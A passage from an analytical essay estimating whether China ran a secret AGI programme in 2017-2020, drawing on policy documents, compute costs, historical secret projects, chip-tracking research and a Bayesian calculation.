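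The difference continued when the two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said AI must always remain under human control, while Trump spoke of "superintelligence" and rejected "globalist" regulation, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later said the leaders had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Ng's (2026) *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* noted that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open.

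VOA translated its story from Mandarin and often wrote "SI" where it meant AI, including in a sentence about the Chinese army. In ten years, a researcher could find an official "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and an English translation about Chinese "SI", both genuine, and easily conclude from an American president's choice of words that Beijing was pursuing superintelligence in 2026.

### Reading later aims back into earlier texts

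Readers who know that the 2026 five-year plan mentions AGI will notice the one phrase in the 2017 Plan that may also refer to it, and overlook the dozens of other topics listed around it. If the surprise of 2022 had come from quantum computing, they would now quote the 2017 Plan's lines on quantum computing instead. The phrase looks like the start of an AGI policy because of later events, most of which began with the release of ChatGPT, an American product that the drafters could not have foreseen.

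After ChatGPT, almost any government with an AI policy would have said something about AGI, whatever it had wanted in 2017, so China's later statements are very weak evidence of its earlier aims. The United States went through a larger change, and nobody infers from it that the White House secretly wanted AGI in 2016. That year, a White House council advised that fears about superintelligent machines should have almost no effect on policy. In 2024, a commission advising Congress called for a Manhattan Project for AGI.

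Individuals change their minds too. Hu Xiaofeng, the general who in 2017 wanted an artificial opponent for war games, co-wrote the 2025 army newspaper article with Rong Ming. They wrote that AGI might escape human control, and that China must guard against an enemy's surprise attack with it. They spelled out 通用人工智能 once and then used the English letters "AGI", so they almost certainly meant the strong sense. This doesn't show that Hu's war games were an early step towards AGI. Software that plays the enemy in an exercise was useful in 2017 for its own sake, and the accounts from that time describe nothing more.

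Later evidence can bear on earlier aims if it records what people did at the time. A 2018 grant that named AGI as its goal would count, even if it were discovered only now, and so would minutes of the meetings at which officials decided to support BIGAI. BIGAI opened in 2020 with the backing of two ministries, so it probably had sponsors by 2019. It is therefore better evidence about the late 2010s than anything the Politburo or the State Council published after 2022, though it shows interest in one institute's research rather than a national aim.

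## How likely is it that a secret AGI programme existed?

The founders of BIGAI put general intelligence in the institute's name, so some officials who wanted AGI in 2020 saw no reason to hide it. Others may have been more discreet. The likelihood of a secret programme depends on its size, because a large project is much harder to hide than a small one.

A national-scale secret programme would have started between 2017 and 2020 with an order from someone who had power over several ministries or the PLA. It would have had its own computing centre and at least several hundred researchers. DeepMind, with about 700 staff, is a fair guide to the size. Small classified research might have involved thirty people in a defence university and a couple of state institutes, working on general or brain-inspired AI, and could have happened without Xi Jinping's knowledge. A project with 150 people would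 fall between these two in both size and chance of staying hidden.

### What each would have needed

GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI released in 2020, was the best-known language model of those years and is a useful yardstick. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that OpenAI used up about $4 million worth of hardware in developing it, including experiments and failed attempts. The estimate counts only the value the chips lost during that work, at about 28 per cent a year.

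That method suits a company that will later use the same chips for other work. The organisers of a secret programme would have had to pay the full price of the hardware up front. Cottier and colleagues put that price at ten to a hundred times the cost of a training run as calculated by their method. For GPT-3, this suggests very roughly $10 million to $300 million. For comparison, the science ministry offered about $126 million in the whole first round of the AI megaproject. A Chinese defence body could have afforded the hardware, but at the upper end of that range it would have been a major purchase.

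OpenAI needed few people to develop GPT-3. It listed 25 contributors, and Cottier and colleagues assumed that a typical contributor spent about a fifth of their time on the model, which is equivalent to about five people working full time. This estimate excludes the staff who ran the computers, and the team could also draw on colleagues at OpenAI and years of published research. For GPT-4, released in 2023, OpenAI listed 284 contributors, and the hardware cost had risen to $90 million.

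Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetical operations. Nvidia's V100 chip, on sale from 2017, could do about 125 trillion a second at best, and a team might get a fifth or a quarter of that in practice. At that rate, a thousand V100s would have needed a little over four months to train GPT-3. Many good systems took far less computation. In 2018 Google trained BERT, one of the best language programs of its day, on 64 chips in four days.

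Research into new methods can require even less computing power. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the technical innovations used in two later models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Eight H100s have about the same peak speed as 64 V100s, which a single laboratory could easily have obtained. But Scher adds that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a team that wanted to lead the field would eventually have needed much more computing power.

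None of this shows what AGI would have cost. GPT-3 was not AGI, and a Chinese team starting in 2017 would have had to discover the method that OpenAI was still working out. If the organisers had followed the advice of Chinese specialists at the time, they might have spent the money on microscopes, monkeys and brain-like hardware rather than large numbers of graphics chips. An investigator who looked only for data centres would have missed such a programme.

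### How the Chinese state keeps research secret

The State Secrets Law in force at the time, revised in 2010, covered science and technology as well as defence. Officials could normally keep top-secret information classified for up to 30 years, secret information for up to 20 and confidential information for up to 10. A top-secret AI project from 2018 could therefore lawfully stay classified until 2048.

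Officials can classify a project's title, budget and members as well as its results. Calls for proposals on classified subjects go only to institutions with a security clearance, and the lists of winners are not published. The PLA's many classified procurement notices show that such secrecy was routine.

In the Chinese text of the 2017 Plan, a bracketed note under the State Council's covering notice reads 此件公开发布 ("this document is publicly released"), which implies that some other documents are not. The notice is number 35 in the State Council's series for 2017. Anyone can look for gaps in the published numbers, but a missing document could as easily be about pensions or a provincial border as about AI.

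The note is some evidence that the whole plan was published. The published text of Made in China 2025, which the State Council issued two years earlier, has a different note, 本文有删减 ("this text has been cut"). Officials evidently had a way to indicate that they were withholding part of a plan, and they didn't use it in 2017. A secret annex on AGI is still possible, but nothing about the document suggests one.

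Secret working papers are much more likely to have existed. In the plan, the State Council told officials to divide up the tasks, name the bodies responsible, set timetables and draw up yearly plans. It also asked for research on how AI would affect national security and the protection of secrets. Such papers would show the government's priorities better than the published plan does, and some probably covered defence. But every large Chinese plan generates internal papers, so their existence doesn't make a hidden AGI programme any more likely.

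### Earlier secret projects

Chinese leaders decided to build an atomic bomb in January 1955 and tested one on 16 October 1964. They could not keep the programme secret until the test. American satellites photographed the test site, and the US Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, said publicly in September 1964 that a test might be close. They hid the details better. American analysts expected a plutonium bomb, but the Chinese one used uranium. The physicist Wang Ganchang, who helped to design it, disappeared from public life and worked under a false name for 17 years.

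The missile programme began in 1956 under Qian Xuesen, an engineer the United States had publicly deported the year before. American intelligence had found its main test range by the early 1960s. The missile and nuclear programmes both needed reactors, factories or launch sites in the desert, which AI research does not. Few foreigners could visit China at the time, whereas in 2018 Chinese AI researchers were flying to conferences and working for American companies.

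The 863 programme is a different kind of precedent because its existence was public. In March 1986 four senior scientists urged Deng Xiaoping to keep up with foreign high technology, and the programme takes its name from that date. Scientists acknowledged its grants in their papers, but officials said much less about its military work on space and lasers. One of its themes was "intelligent computers", partly in response to Japan's fifth-generation project, but the researchers built fairly conventional supercomputers instead. If the state paid for secret work on general AI in 2018, a closed section of an open programme is the most likely place for it.

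In the most relevant case, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) revealed that a team in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype lithography machine that uses extreme ultraviolet light. Such machines print the smallest circuits on advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. The prototype, finished in early 2025, produced the required light but had not yet made a working chip.

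Recruits from ASML received identity cards in false names and had to use those names with former colleagues they recognised. Huawei, the electronics company that coordinated the work, kept its teams apart so that none knew what the others were doing. Some staff slept on site during the week and had restricted phone use. Reuters reported that thousands of engineers across the country took part in the wider effort.

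That effort was part of a six-year government push for self-sufficiency in chips, so the project had stayed hidden for six years at most. The account relies mainly on two unnamed people, and the Chinese authorities did not comment, but it is detailed and partly supported by documents. In April 2025, when the prototype already existed, ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. He may still be right about a usable machine, which Reuters described in 2026 as years from production. But he gave no sign of knowing how far China had got, although he had perhaps the best reason of anyone to follow its progress.

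Outsiders could have seen parts of the project earlier. Government documents advertised signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan for chip experts working abroad. A former ASML specialist's team in Shanghai filed eight patents on light sources in 18 months, and a state optics institute advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers. China had also publicly stated its goals for chips. The organisation and progress of the work were secret, but anyone who knew about chips could have guessed that something like it was under way.

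These examples probably make secrecy look harder than it is, because undiscovered projects can't be among them. The average time before discovery is therefore too short by an unknown amount.

### The traces each would leave

The people would be the hardest part of a national-scale programme to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that hundreds to thousands of experts worldwide can contribute to frontier AI or advanced chips, and Scher estimates that there are tens of thousands of AI researchers. China had only some of these people, and the State Council admitted in the 2017 Plan that the country had far too few top AI specialists. If several hundred had stopped publishing in 2018, their students and foreign co-authors would probably have noticed.

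The obvious recruits for a secret programme, such as Shi Luping of the Tianjic project, Huang Tiejun and BIGAI's founder Song-Chun Zhu, stayed in public view. This is good evidence against a Chinese version of the bomb project that employed the country's best AI scientists, but weaker evidence against one staffed by people unknown abroad. The chip project, for example, had around 100 recent graduates taking lithography machines apart, and no foreign analyst would have noticed their absence from the journals.

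Chip purchases in these years are poor evidence of whether a secret programme existed. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how inspectors might catch a state hiding AI chips. The state might under-report a factory's output, install undeclared machines in a declared factory, build a secret factory, or divert chips from data centres or during transport. To detect this, inspectors need records of where the chips are supposed to be. Nobody was keeping such records in 2018, and the United States did not impose sweeping controls on advanced chip technology until 2022. A defence institute could have bought a thousand V100s through a university or a cloud company without surprising anyone.

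Records of who owns AI chips are still incomplete. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI could match 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the rest, it could trace 1.12 million only to "China".

Satellites would not have helped much either. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, they reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones, mostly because cooling equipment distinguishes a data centre from other large buildings. A cluster of a thousand V100s, enough to train GPT-3 in four months, would have used less than one megawatt including servers and cooling, and could have fitted unnoticed into an ordinary university building.

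Money is a better clue. The same 2025 survey of verification methods suggests tracking purchases of chips, raw materials and data-centre parts, because covert AI projects are expensive. Investigators can also compare company records. In 2026, for example, Reuters used corporate and recruitment documents to find that two Chinese firms in its report on chip tools shared a Shanghai address. A national-scale AGI programme would have needed suppliers, landlords and job advertisements for years, although a team of thirty researchers on an existing payroll would have needed hardly any of these.

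*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that even a carefully compartmentalised state project involves many people, any of whom might talk. Foreign spies may also find it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that human sources, intercepted communications and hacking can work without the other state's cooperation. But intelligence agencies often keep what they learn secret, so a programme could have left traces the public has never seen.

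A successful secret programme should have produced something remarkable within eight years, but everything on the Chinese market can be explained without one. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) quotes researchers at leading Chinese laboratories who said they were still months or more behind the Americans. The best Chinese models come from companies that are open about their ambitions. DeepSeek and Zhipu both say they are pursuing AGI, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US*. This is strong evidence that no secret programme succeeded, but one that tried to copy a brain and failed could have closed quietly in 2021.

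### Reasons to expect a secret programme, and reasons not to

Rivalry with the United States is the most obvious motive for a secret programme. In 2018 Washington began pressing the Netherlands not to sell China the most advanced lithography machines, and by 2019 China was recruiting chip experts abroad with large bonuses. If China's leaders believed that AGI would decide the rivalry, they had reason to start work on it and keep quiet. The PLA was interested in software for commanders, so AGI would also have had a military use. The Shenzhen laboratory suggests that the state could organise secret research on a large scale.

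But the chip project had advantages that an AGI programme would have lacked. One former ASML engineer told Reuters that China was not "starting from zero", because commercial machines already existed. The team had old machines to take apart and people who had worked on the originals, whereas no AGI existed in 2018 to study. Researchers who don't know which approach will work learn a great deal from other people's failures, and a team that can't discuss its own work gets less help in return.

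The reasons for secrecy were also weaker for AGI than for the chip project. The chip team was using restricted parts and the knowledge of a foreign company's former staff, and could have lost both if it had been exposed. An AI laboratory in 2018 could buy its chips legally and read most of the important research for free. Officials who wanted AGI could get much of what they needed by funding universities openly, which would also have attracted better people than a secret programme.

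Much research that might lead to AGI was public. The State Council's long-term science plan of 2006 made brain science and cognition a priority, according to NDU Press (2021). In a study of papers from 2018 to 2022, CSET found a significant body of Chinese research on technologies that might lead to AGI, among a much larger number of routine applications. This doesn't rule out classified work, since a state can publish some research and hide the rest, as China did in the 863 programme, but it leaves less for a secret programme to do.

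Most of the talent was in companies. RAND's *China's Evolving Industrial Policy for AI* (2025) attributes most of the growth in Chinese AI to private firms, and the position was similar in 2018. This is weaker evidence against a secret state programme than it seems, because the state can work through a company, as Huawei's part in the chip project shows. Still, Baidu and Tencent had foreign shareholders and offices in the United States, and their researchers could easily leave for another employer, so a secret programme inside either would have been unusually hard to hide.

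China's reliance on foreign chips is weaker evidence against a secret programme than people often suppose, because the chips were still available from 2017 to 2020. The State Council admitted in the 2017 Plan that China was well behind in advanced chips, and a planner thinking ten years ahead would have worried that the United States might cut off the supply. But dependence on Nvidia was a reason to build Chinese chips, which the state tried to do, and hardly a reason to avoid AI research in the meantime.

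The strongest reason for doubt is that China's leaders probably didn't expect AGI soon. Pan Yunhe, who inspired much of the 2017 Plan, thought it unlikely within 60 years. In 2026, AFP's *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks* quoted Brian Tse of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, who said Beijing saw AI as a general-purpose technology and not a "god-in-a-box". Official opinion may be changing. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) describes a November 2026 article in the Party journal *Qiushi* that warned of an "intelligence explosion" threatening human survival. But that article is weak evidence of what anyone in the leadership believed in 2018.

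Doubts among senior leaders would have mattered much less to a small group. A general in charge of long-term research might spend a few million yuan on an idea he thought had a 2 per cent chance of working. Defence research agencies everywhere fund long shots, and DARPA exists largely to do so.

### What intelligence agencies have said

No Western intelligence agency appears to have said publicly that China ran a secret AGI programme in these years. In its 2025 annual threat assessment, the US intelligence community judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030. The State Council had announced much the same aim in 2017, so the assessment adds little to what was already known.

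Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission that called for a Manhattan Project for AGI, made the boldest official American claim when he said in 2024 that China was racing towards AGI. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* searched the commission's report for evidence and found very little about what China intended to do with AI, beyond wanting an industry that could withstand American pressure. Helberg did not answer the newsletter's questions. He may have seen classified material, but the commission had good reason to publish its best evidence, because it was asking Congress for a very large programme.

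In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote an article about the dangers of AI. According to Mint and AFP, he was concerned about threats to China's national security and about foreign adversaries who might exploit the technology. Neither outlet mentions a Chinese AGI programme in its account of the article.

The silence of Western agencies is weak evidence against a secret programme, since they might have found nothing or found something and protected the source. Their silence is slightly better evidence against a national-scale programme, because by 2026 American officials had argued in public for years about how fast China was moving, and some of them would have gained a lot by leaking proof.

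### Putting numbers on the lack of evidence

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change an estimate. Here the evidence is that nobody has found a credible public trace of a secret programme. The calculation uses three numbers: how likely the programme seemed before considering this evidence (the prior), how likely it is that nobody would have found a trace if the programme had existed, and how likely that is if it hadn't. The numbers below are illustrations, not measurements.

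The first case is a national-scale programme, with an assumed prior probability of 5 per cent. If such a programme existed, the assumed chance that it left no public trace is 30 per cent. If there was none, the assumed chance of no apparent trace is 98 per cent rather than 100, because false rumours can look credible. In 1,000 histories of China that fit these assumptions, 50 would contain a programme, and 15 of those would show no trace. Of the 950 without a programme, 931 would show no trace. So 946 histories would look like the real one, and 15 of these, or about 1.6 per cent, would contain a programme.

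Suppose the prior probability of small classified research is 30 per cent, and that such research has a 90 per cent chance of leaving no public sign. Out of 1,000 possible histories, 300 include the research, and 270 of those show no public sign of it. Of the 700 without it, 686 show no sign. The probability of small research, given no public sign, is therefore 270 out of 956, or about 28 per cent. The lack of public signs hardly changes the estimate, because small research would usually leave none.

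One simple assumption produces figures close to both estimates of the chance of staying hidden. Suppose each member of a secret project has a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of exposing it, by talking, defecting or making a mistake. A project with 700 people would then have about a 33 per cent chance of going eight years without exposure, and one with 30 people about a 95 per cent chance. Headcount alone therefore explains most of the difference, although people don't really leak independently of one another, and purchases and buildings add risks of their own.

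The table shows what happens with other inputs. The chance of silence if there was no programme stays at 98 per cent throughout.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of no trace if it existed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| National-scale programme | 5% | 30% | 1.6% |
| | 1% | 30% | 0.3% |
| | 20% | 30% | 7% |
| | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| | 5% | 60% | 3% |
| | 20% | 60% | 13% |
| Small classified research | 30% | 90% | 28% |
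| | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| | 80% | 90% | 79% |
| | 30% | 50% | 18% |

For a national-scale programme, doubling either the prior or the chance of staying hidden roughly doubles the result. Someone who thinks that the Chinese state is exceptionally good at secrecy and that its leaders had a serious motive can reach 13 per cent. A prior of 20 per cent cannot produce a result above 50 per cent, because silence cannot raise the estimate when a programme would have made silence less likely. The 98 per cent figure has little effect. If it were 90 per cent, the two main results would be 1.7 and 30 per cent.

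The probability that small-scale secret research existed depends almost entirely on the prior, which depends mostly on what counts as such research. The definition used here includes secret work on brain-inspired AI. The PLA had good uses for efficient brain-like chips in drones and missiles, and some of that work was very probably classified, so a prior of 30 per cent looks too low and 80 per cent would be easy to defend. If the definition covered only teams that were trying to build AGI, 10 per cent might be more reasonable. Two people who agreed about everything that happened in China could therefore put the probability at 79 and 9 per cent because they used different definitions.

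A reader can also easily count the same evidence twice. The 5 per cent prior for a national-scale programme should already reflect Pan's scepticism, the thinly spread megaproject money and the late start of the brain project, because those are reasons to doubt that anyone gave the order. The absence of leaks or missing scientists should enter only later, when the prior is updated. A reader who sets the prior at 1 per cent because "we would have heard about it" has already counted this evidence, and shouldn't count it again to get to 0.3 per cent.

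Good positive evidence would change the estimate much more than further silence would. For example, several insiders might describe a national-scale AGI programme to Reuters in as much detail as others have described the Shenzhen laboratory. If the chance of such a report were 20 per cent with a real programme and 0.5 per cent without one, the report would raise the same 5 per cent prior to about 68 per cent.
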